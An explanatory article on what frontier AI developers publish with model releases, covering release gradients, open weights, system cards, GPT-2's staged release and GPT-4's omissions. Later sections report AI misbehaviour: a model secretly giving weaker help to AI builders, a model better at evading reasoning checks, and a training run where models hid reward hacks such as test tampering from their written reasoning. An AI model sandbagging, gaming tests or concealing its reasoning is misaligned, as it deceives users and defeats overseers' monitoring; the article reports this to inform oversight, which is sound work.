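# What AI developers publish when they release a frontier model

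## What a developer can publish with a new model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta releases one, it also decides what to publish alongside the model. It may let people use the model over the internet and say little about it. It may also publish a long document on how it tested the model for dangerous abilities, or post the model itself for anyone to download. These choices affect how much researchers, customers and governments can check for themselves, and no standards body makes them for the developer. Some developers release a model, or information about it, in steps over months, a practice called staged disclosure.

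### How a model comes to exist

A language model such as GPT or Claude is a very large collection of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. To build one, the developer first gathers and filters text and other data. In training, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of weights until the system can predict text well enough to write like a person. The developer then tunes the model, often with the help of people who rate its answers so that further training favours the better ones. Finally, the developer tests the model, adds safeguards and sets up servers so the public can use it.

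Each step produces something the developer could publish. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) separates "direct" assets, which let an outsider use or study the finished model, from "indirect" assets, which help an outsider understand how the developer built it or build another model.

API access, a direct asset, lets a customer's program send the model questions over the network while the developer keeps the weights. Outsiders can run experiments that the developer did not choose, and can sometimes recover facts that it withheld. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that researchers used a testing toolkit from EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API. The developer can monitor each user's activity and cut off anyone's access. It can also switch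 to a different version of the model without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

Outsiders who have a model's weights can run a copy on their own machines, and that copy stays the same. Researchers can retrain it for new purposes and study the numbers inside it, as is often necessary in interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Users can also remove the safeguards, and nobody can take the copies back. *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a set of recommendations from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, warns that after such a release the developer cannot shut down the systems that others build on the model.

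Among the indirect assets, training code lets someone with enough computers repeat the training and see how the developer filtered the data. Researchers can search the data itself for private or copyrighted material, or retrain the model without part of the data to see what changes. Developers rarely release the data. A technical report describes how the developer built the model and how the model scores on tests. Liang and colleagues point out that a detailed enough report could be as useful to a well-funded reader as the model, though in practice reports leave out too much for anyone to reproduce the model from them alone.

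A developer can also publish results, such as benchmark scores and Arena ratings. Benchmark scores come from fixed sets of test questions and let a buyer compare models before paying for any of them. The developer has usually run the tests itself. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), for example, labels its own comparison of leading open and closed models "mostly vendor-run". Arena ratings come from a public site, earlier called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. The site turns the votes into a rating on a scale like the one used in chess. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, entered Arena's ranking for website code in first place with 1679 points. These ratings show which answers people preferred, but they don't measure a model's risks.

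A system card is the developer's document on a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. It can contain results that most outsiders cannot produce themselves. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. Anthropic ran many of the tests on Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is directly available only to vetted users.

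### From fully closed to fully open

Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, arranged the ways to release a model along a gradient of six levels, with examples from 2018 to 2022.

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the model, or perhaps even knows of it. The public knew DeepMind's Gopher only from a paper.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer opens the model in steps. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019.
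3. Hosted: people type requests into the developer's website or app, as with the image generator Midjourney.
4. API access: outside programs can call the model, as with GPT-3.
5. Downloadable: anyone, or anyone the developer approves, can fetch the weights, while other parts such as the training data may stay private.
6. Fully open: everything is public, data included. BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand volunteer and academic researchers built together, is an example.

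Moving down the list makes outside audits easier and misuse harder to control. The second level doesn't fit the scale well because it describes a timetable, and a model on that timetable ends up at another level. GPT-2, for example, has long been downloadable. The level also covers two different practices. In a staged release, the developer publishes the weights of smaller versions first and larger ones later. In staged access, it opens one finished model to chosen users first and to wider groups later, up to general availability, when any paying or registered user can get access. Either timetable can fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

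Solaiman found that large companies had moved towards the closed end of the gradient after GPT-2, and that the open language models tended to be those with fewer than six billion weights. That pattern has since weakened. Of the 96 models that the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) tracks, 51% are open in some way. OpenAI eventually opened GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed, and in 2025 released gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. The gradient therefore classifies individual models, and a company's last release does not reliably predict how open its next one will be.

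*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argued that the debate had focused too narrowly on the decision to release a model. A published model is of no use to someone who cannot run it. The paper divided access into resources (chiefly computing power), technical usability, and utility (including the languages a model handles and the quality of its documentation).

Running a large model requires expensive hardware. One calculation uses Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. At 16-bit precision each weight takes two bytes, so the weights alone fill 810 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 processor holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes eleven of them. Very long inputs need another 123 gigabytes, which brings the total to twelve processors. At $25,000 each, they cost about $300,000, before servers and electricity. Halving the precision reduces this to eight processors,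 which cost $200,000.

Running DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with public weights, required at least $256,000 of hardware. The same money would have bought about 230 billion tokens (word fragments) of output from DeepSeek's own API, which charged $1.10 per million. For a university group with a small budget, the weights of a large model may therefore add little to what an API already provides. In a 2026 survey of developers that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 27% of the 1,411 respondents named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, the most common answer.

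The paper's own comparison also shows a limit to this argument. Other companies had bought the hardware and were selling API access to Llama 3.1, so people who couldn't have run the model themselves could still use it. No other company can do this for GPT-4 without OpenAI's consent. The release decision determines what is possible, and money and skill then determine who benefits. Money and skill also affect misuse, whether or not the weights are public, because high costs deter some attackers and an easy interface helps those with little technical knowledge.

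### Open weights and open source

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, even if the developer withholds everything else. An open-source model also comes with its code and enough information about its training data to rebuild the model, though people often call any downloadable model "open source".

The second definition comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition of open-source software and extended it to AI in October 2024. Under its rules, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". It does not have to publish all the training data, but it must describe where any data it cannot share came from and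 how it selected, labelled and filtered that data. It must also list all the public or purchasable data and where to get it.

Hardly any prominent model meets this standard. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe that the definition requires. Some smaller projects do publish everything. A public consortium in Switzerland released a national model with its weights, data and training code, and AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* cites OLMo, from the American research institute AI2, as another example. Full publication is therefore possible, but the developers of the best-known open models have chosen not to do it.

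A permissive licence does not make up for missing training data. RedMonk classes Moonshot's Kimi K2 as open-weight even though Moonshot presented its licence as the MIT licence, a standard open-source one. The missing data mainly limits outsiders' ability to explain a model's behaviour. With the weights, they can test and alter that behaviour, but they cannot trace it to the texts that produced it. The Open Source Initiative adds in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that the original developer's unseen choices become the defaults in everything that others build on the model.

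### From model cards to system cards

Today's system cards descend from the much shorter model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed publishing a card of one to two pages with every released machine-learning model. One concern was systems such as commercial face recognition, whose far higher error rates on darker-skinned women came to light only after companies had started using them. A model card would therefore report performance separately for different groups of people, including groups defined by combinations such as age and sex. It would also state the model's intended uses and which uses to avoid. The paper's examples were a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

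From the start, the proposal's template allowed that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and the proposal did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

The cards have since grown much longer, and their main subject has changed. Mitchell and her co-authors asked which people a model fails, but developers of frontier models now write chiefly about what harm the model could do or help someone do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to more than seventy pages, with long chapters on deception and on whether humans can monitor the model's reasoning. Its chapter on data and training is short, starting on page 6 and ending by page 7. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) summarizes the data for GPT-5.2 in one sentence, as public information from the internet, material from partners, and information that users,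 trainers and researchers provided or generated.

Developers now disclose unflattering findings about risks. OpenAI reported in the card for its November models that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading some checks on its written reasoning (discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). In its September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low". Readers have to rely on the developer for most such results, although both companies also include tests by outside bodies.

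Comparing model cards from different companies is harder than it should be because developers use different section names. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Usage instructions alone appeared under 97 of them. They also had language models grade 50 models' documentation for completeness. Some large developers, including Anthropic and xAI, scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The grades measure whether a developer wrote something substantial on a topic, not whether it was accurate.

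### Custom, promise and law

A developer that publishes a system card because its rivals do is following a custom, which it can drop without breaking any commitment. In 2022, Liang and colleagues thought that even customs were missing. They proposed a review board to develop them, but the developer would still make the final decision on each request for access.

A voluntary promise binds somewhat more, because outsiders can compare the developer's conduct with what it promised. The main example is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Partnership on AI's guidance offers promises that developers can adopt, including a public "key ingredient list" of a model's size, architecture, computing power and approach to training data, but it commits only the companies that adopt it. Developers can also leave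 promises unfulfilled for a long time with no penalty beyond harm to their reputation. Meta kept the weights of its model Muse Spark private at launch and later promised to open them, but RedMonk noted that it had not done so by early September 2026.

Where the law requires disclosure, a government can penalise a developer for not publishing. In late 2025, Mamirov and colleagues still described AI transparency as "largely voluntary", although the European Union's AI Act already contained documentation requirements.

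Releases from late 2025 to November 2026 show how much practice varies. OpenAI offered its newest models through its products and API (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) and documented them in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Anthropic offered a single model to different audiences under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The model's system card, reviewed in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), includes a report by the outside evaluator METR.

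| Developer and model | Weights | What else outsiders received | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November 2026) | Withheld | Use through ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API; a system card | OpenAI, OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Withheld | Fable for all users, Mythos for organisations that apply and qualify; a system card | Anthropic, Mowshowitz |
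| Google, Gemini 3 (late 2025) | Withheld | Documentation with sections on training data, architecture and safety tests | Mamirov and colleagues |
| Meta, Muse Spark (status in September 2026) | Withheld | A promise to open the model later | RedMonk |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 (status in September 2026) | Downloadable, under a stricter licence than Kimi K2's | An Arena score for website code | RedMonk, Mozilla |

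## How GPT-2's weights were released in stages

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, language researchers usually published their models in full. Google had done so with BERT less than six months earlier. OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2 and released the rest over the following nine months.

The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. It could continue a passage coherently for a page or more, but its output was erratic. On subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

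### Four releases in nine months

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was holding the model back because people could use it to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as misleading news, spam and phishing messages. The company called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. It conceded that other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI set no date for publishing the rest and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months.

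In May OpenAI released the second-smallest version and posted an update calling its approach "staged release". It judged that this version carried a higher risk of misuse than the smallest one but a much lower risk than the full model, and it believed many others could already train a similar model. It also began sharing the two larger versions privately with partners in AI and security research.

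OpenAI released the third version in August. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although it knew of no public copy of the largest version. It had also found that readers considered the model's text believable and that software had trouble detecting it, both of which were reasons for caution. OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, unless misuse of the August version or a partner's research changed its mind.

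OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. It said that the largest version was only slightly more convincing than the one already public, that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and that the weights would help researchers build detectors. Although other developers had released larger language models since August, OpenAI wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

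| Release in 2019 | Weights in the version | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a first analysis of detection |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A trained detector and a model card |

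OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later restated them as the figures in the table.

### What the researchers studied between releases

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the technical report OpenAI published in August 2019 and revised in November, says the time between releases was meant for weighing risks and benefits as the models got larger. Four outside institutions helped research GPT-2. Cornell University studied whether people believed its text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors still worked after the model was fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrower set of texts.

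Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the Cornell research. In the experiment OpenAI reported in August, a person generated samples with GPT-2 and chose which to show readers, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. In one group, 72% of readers judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. The 72% figure reflects what a person and the model can do together, so it overstates how convincing unselected GPT-2 text would be.

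For the November decision, researchers at Cornell compared three sizes of GPT-2. Based on readers' answers, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to publish. The weakness in this reasoning is that each release becomes the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases can add up to a large one without any single step looking risky. The total increase from the 355-million version to the full model was 0.84 points.

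In August OpenAI put the accuracy of existing methods for detecting GPT-2's text in the low to mid-90s per cent, and estimated that a system in real use would need 99.9% to 99.99%. High accuracy matters because people wrote most of the text online. A detector that misjudges one human text in twenty would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts, while one that errs once in ten thousand would flag 100. By November OpenAI had trained a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, which it still considered too low for use without human judgement and other evidence, such as data about the account that posted a text. Text from larger versions of the model was also harder to detect. Publishing the detector helped researchers but also let people practise evading it.

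The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models wrote propaganda for each. This showed that extremists could adapt the model, but not that any had done so. OpenAI's own search for misuse found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. The company acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It also expected misuse to become more likely as models wrote more reliably, so the lack of observed misuse after the smaller releases was weak evidence about the full model.

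### The dispute over withholding the model

Many academic researchers criticized the February announcement. Some said the model was nothing special, and others said OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, objected that a few journalists had access to the full model before outside researchers did, and that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. OpenAI had published a list of possible harms without rigorously assessing them, and nobody else could do so without the model. The EFF asked OpenAI to give academics full access.

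It also rejected the term "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. There, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the vendor, waits for a repair and then publishes. But no vendor could repair society's exposure to convincing fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, made a broader case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that public awareness doesn't protect people from a bomb but does make them harder to fool with edited photographs. On this view, the best protection against GPT-2 was wide familiarity with it. Zhang added that other researchers need the model to verify results, and he feared that they would copy OpenAI's secrecy.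 He accepted a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date.

Eric Zelikman, also at Stanford, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He doubted that scepticism would work as well for text, because people use language for nearly everything they tell each other. His main worry was astroturfing, the faking of popular support. Campaigners had already flooded an American regulator with fake comments, which were detected because their wording was nearly identical. A model like GPT-2 could write endless different short comments. Zelikman expected a copy to appear online within months whatever OpenAI did, but he still thought that withholding the model would set a useful precedent. The field could practise making release decisions on a model with limited consequences before it had to decide about a dangerous one, and lawmakers would have some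 time to respond.

The two disagreed mainly about whether awareness is enough of a defence. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, found merit on both sides in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He estimated that another organisation would need at least a couple of months and $50,000 to $100,000 to train an equivalent model, which would give people time to prepare. But a foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily pay that much, while many of the people who might build defences could not. He concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

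### The copies that others built

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate, spent about a week training a model the same size as the full GPT-2, on hardware at least as powerful as OpenAI's. He at first intended to publish it. In an *Addendum* to his posts, he reported that with OpenAI's help he had found his model to be far weaker than GPT-2. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and his model scored 109 (lower is better). Leahy blamed differences in the training set-up, since OpenAI had not published all the details. He thought the faults would be easy to fix, but he decided not to release the model, partly because someone could use it as a shortcut to a better one.

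After the August release and before November, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling rebuilt the largest version of GPT-2 and published their version's weights. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. The group adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and collected web pages using the method OpenAI had described. Their model scored about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. They argued that secrecy offered little protection because so many others could do the same, and that large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

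The critics were therefore right that others could rebuild GPT-2, and Howard's lower cost estimate matched the Brown group's figure. But a public copy of similar quality took at least six months to appear, and anyone could already download it when OpenAI published the full model in November.

Withholding the weights made verifying OpenAI's results slower and less exact. Gokaslan and colleagues confirmed many of the results with their own copy of the model, but they could not tell whether they had filtered their data in the same way as OpenAI, and their repeated attempts to contact GPT-2's developers failed. The charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity is harder to settle. The announcement drew attention, but it would have done so whether or not OpenAI sincerely feared misuse.

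For a while, some developers followed the precedent that Zelikman had hoped for. Grover's developers withheld its larger versions, Hugging Face chose not to release a large version of a conversational model based on GPT-2, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. Legislators made less progress in that time. The timeline that OpenAI published in August lists OpenAI's testimony to the US Congress about synthetic media, but no new law.

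People involved in the release still disagree about what it proved. In 2025 OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* cited GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution", which the company attributed to an earlier belief that AI with human-level abilities would arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release, replied that this belief had played no part in it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The 2019 announcement supports him, since it discusses spam, impersonation and fake news and does not mention human-level AI. Brundage also feared that OpenAI was setting a standard that would require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to justify caution.

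Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the announcement, took a middle position in an essay quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). Clark compared the decision to a trade in a financial market, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. By then anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for about $20. The kind of harm was also hard to foresee. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that misuse of the models behind its API often differed from what the company had feared most.

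### When releasing in stages can work

A staged release is useful only if people can learn about the larger versions from the smaller ones. This was partly true of GPT-2. The credibility of its text rose gradually with size, so someone who had tested the 774-million version would not have been surprised by the full model. But OpenAI found that detectors became more accurate after training on the output of larger versions, so defenders who had only the small ones would have built weaker tools. The company had reduced this problem in May by publishing sample texts from all four sizes. Cornell's key result also came from testing the full model, which OpenAI had shared privately. If an important ability had appeared only at the largest size, testing the smaller versions would not have revealed it.

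The delay also has to end before rivals catch up. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's dissertation, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, treats coordination as a requirement for staged release. OpenAI persuaded some groups to wait, but it had no power over the others, and a single publication was enough to end the delay. Shevlane found that the customs of an open scientific field made such restrictions precarious. A university group with donated computing could replicate GPT-2 at a cost of $50,000, but far fewer groups could replicate a model that costs many millions to train.

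Finally, someone has to study the model between stages. Solaiman estimates that substantial research into a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. OpenAI's partners did study GPT-2 between releases, but OpenAI chose them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that independent audits take place during staged releases, and that a neutral board decide who gets early access. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would deny them access to the next model.

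### How the meaning of the term changed

Each of OpenAI's steps in 2019 was permanent because it made weights public. With GPT-3, the company moved to API access. Developers that work this way don't need to publish smaller versions first. They can add users gradually, or hold back riskier features such as fine-tuning until they have seen how people use the rest. By 2025, Nolan could illustrate "staged deployment" with a small group of internal testers trying a model before a larger group of users.

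This newer practice, staged access, changes the conditions for success. Early users test the same model that everyone else will get, so nobody has to extrapolate from a smaller one. The uncertainty is now about the users, because a few trusted testers may not try what thousands of strangers will. The developer can also pause or reverse the rollout, as long as the weights have not leaked. But rivals can still overtake the developer, and the interval only delays release unless someone uses it for testing or defence. Anthropic staged access in 2026 when it gave selected partners the first access to Claude Mythos Preview.

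## What the GPT-4 technical report left out

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the weights private, as it had with GPT-3, but this time it also withheld most details of how it had built the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers test results and risks at length. OpenAI disclosed little more about the model's construction than that GPT-4 is a Transformer (the usual design for language models), that it learned to predict text from public and licensed data, and that OpenAI then tuned it using human ratings. The company withheld the model's size, the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the computing power, the make-up of the data and the details of the training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

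### What OpenAI did publish

OpenAI gave GPT-4 dozens of exams written for people. On a simulated American bar exam, it scored 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th. OpenAI also reported poor results, including a rating below the fifth percentile on the programming-contest site Codeforces. It looked for exam questions that GPT-4 had seen in training, ran each exam again without them, and reported the lower score. It dropped the results from a test collection called BIG-bench after finding that parts of it had accidentally been included in the training data. Readers have to trust these checks because only OpenAI can search that data.

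The most technical part of the report is about predicting a model's performance from smaller ones. A training run as large as GPT-4's costs too much to repeat with different settings, so a developer wants to know in advance how it will turn out. OpenAI measured the loss of much smaller models, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting text, and fitted a curve to the results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

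C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the small models. Because b is negative, the loss L falls as computing power grows, but it never drops below c. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. OpenAI used a similar method to forecast how many short programming problems GPT-4 would solve, and recorded the forecasts before training ended. The forecasts were accurate for most of the problems OpenAI included, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

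The report's charts give computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see that the curve fits but can't tell how much computing power any model used.

### The contrast with GPT-3

Three years earlier, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, had described GPT-3 in far more detail.

| | GPT-3 paper (2020) | GPT-4 report (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 175 billion weights, plus seven smaller versions | Withheld |
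| Architecture | 96 layers, with their dimensions | A Transformer; the rest withheld |
| Data | Five sources, with the size of each and its share of training | Public and licensed data |
| Training | 300 billion tokens, with batch sizes and learning rates | Tuned with human ratings; the rest withheld |
| Hardware | V100 processors in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |

OpenAI did not publish the number of weights in GPT-4 or the number of tokens it was trained on. Readers can use those two numbers to estimate the computation a model's training took, at roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For GPT-3, this comes to about 3 × 10^23 operations, from which an outsider can estimate the cost or the energy used.

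Brown and colleagues also admitted that a bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, despite their attempt to remove them, and that retraining the model would have cost too much. They estimated how much this had inflated the scores, and marked or left out the doubtful ones.

### Competition, misuse and copyright

A developer spends heavily on finding out which designs and data work, and a rival who can read the results avoids paying for the failed attempts. The Brown University students who rebuilt GPT-2, for example, followed OpenAI's published method for collecting web pages. But a company can compete without hiding everything. Google competes with OpenAI, yet its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* identifies the Gemini 2.5 models as sparse mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. A developer can also share details in confidence with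 people who aren't rivals. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to do this so that third parties could advise it on how to weigh secrecy against the scientific value of openness.

The safety argument for withholding details is that they might help people build a similar model without safeguards. A developer can't take back published instructions, just as it can't take back published weights. Connor Leahy blamed the weakness of his GPT-2 copy on details that OpenAI had not published, which suggests that omissions do slow imitators down. But few groups could afford to train a model like GPT-4, and those that could would employ researchers able to work out much of the method themselves. The danger also depends on which details are published, since a complete training recipe would help an imitator a great deal and the number of weights very little. Some details, such as whether the developer had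 filtered dangerous material out of the data, would help outsiders assess safety. OpenAI gave one joint explanation for all its omissions, so readers can't tell which ones protect the public rather than the business.

OpenAI did not mention copyright, but a full list of training sources could expose a developer to lawsuits. The New York Times sued the company in December 2023 over the use of its articles. Naming the books used in training gives claimants evidence and makes a developer easier to sue than a rival that discloses nothing. The risk of lawsuits explains the secrecy but is a weaker justification for it, because authors who cannot find out whether a company used their work cannot object or ask for payment.

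OpenAI was also vague about books before GPT-4. Two of GPT-3's five sources were collections of books, which made up about 16% of the training mix, and Brown and colleagues described them only as "internet-based books corpora". Later descriptions of training data give even less detail. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* model card lists web documents, code, images, audio and video, without naming collections or giving amounts. Anthropic was a little more specific about Claude 4. In a passage that Willison quotes, it said that its sources included paid contractors and users who had opted in, and that website owners could identify its web crawler and opt out.

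### Distillation and hidden reasoning

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival can send a model large numbers of questions through its API and train its own model on the answers. Answers that include reasoning are especially useful because a model trained on them can learn the method as well as the result. Many recent models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

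This gives developers a reason to hide the raw text. For Claude 4, Anthropic had a smaller model summarize the longer chains of thought, but Willison concluded that users still mostly saw the whole text. By 2026 Anthropic was also screening requests. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 checks prompts for signs of distillation and either refuses suspicious ones or passes them to a weaker model.

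Developers who want protection from distillation can argue that a distiller gets the benefit of expensive research for the price of API access, and may leave out the original model's safeguards. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

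Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In the same report, one American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

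Even if the accusation is correct, it justifies only limited secrecy. Distillation works from a model's outputs, so it is a reason to hide the model's reasoning and watch for suspicious customers, but hardly a reason to hide the number of weights or the sources of the data. Hiding the reasoning also hinders outside safety research. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes the chain of thought as a boon for safety researchers, even though it can be incomplete, and outsiders who see only a summary cannot tell what was left out.

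### How the system card grew

The system card that OpenAI attached to the GPT-4 report covered risks such as bias, disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity, and described how experts had tried to make the model misbehave. Later cards covered more topics. Anthropic (2025) added its first assessments of a model's alignment and welfare in its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, with exploratory work on misalignment.

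Developers did not resume publishing construction details as their cards got longer. Anthropic published a lengthy card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 without disclosing their size, architecture, training data or methods. One reason the cards cover safety tests but not construction is that developers had promised the tests. Anthropic ran many of the tests in its 2025 card to meet commitments in its safety framework, and no similar promise covered construction. Another reason is that a developer can describe most risks without helping a rival.

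The longer cards have given critics specific disclosures to challenge. In the card for Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help to people building advanced AI, without telling them. Researchers objected, and Anthropic quickly changed the system so that users would know when it refused a request or handed the request to another model.

### Inside the card for Gemini 4 Argon

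Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, shows how a long card is organised. A chapter on safeguards follows the summary, on pages 8 to 12. It includes about a page on model training as one of several ways to make the model safer. Google then describes the protections that operate while people use the model, how it monitors accounts, and how it guards against harmful actions by the model itself. The chapter ends with access for trusted users through the Fairwind Program.

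From page 13, Google explains how it tested Argon against its safety framework. This part covers outside testing and elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities with suitable prompts, tools and settings.

The next 34 pages cover misuse of the model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each, Google describes how someone might use the model to cause harm, tests whether the model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and gives a conclusion. For weapons, it also considers whether the model recognised the tests and deliberately did badly. Another eight pages assess the safeguards, including how well they resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around them).

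In the chapter on loss of control, which starts on page 63, Google concludes that AI isn't significantly speeding up AI research as a whole, although it is automating some parts of the work. Google also lists the key assumptions behind its overall judgement, so critics can challenge specific ones. An alignment assessment starting on page 90 covers cheating and overreach, among other things.

### The penalty on written reasoning

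Google also used the release to disclose a mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The shortcuts were reward hacks, which earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as tampering with tests so that a program passes them. Under such a penalty, a model can improve its score either by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

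Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's report. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, even though features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention, which someone checking only the reasoning would have missed, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

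The run was small and not part of any production model, so these figures do not show how often Argon hides its shortcuts. They do matter for reading any system card that quotes a model's reasoning, because harmless-looking reasoning is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the developer has penalised what the model writes. Outsiders usually can't find out whether the developer has done this.

### What readers cannot check

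To verify a result in a system card, an outsider first needs the test questions. Developers have good reasons to keep some of them private, since questions about weapons can be dangerous and published questions can end up in training data. But without them, an outsider cannot judge whether a test was hard enough or measured the right thing.

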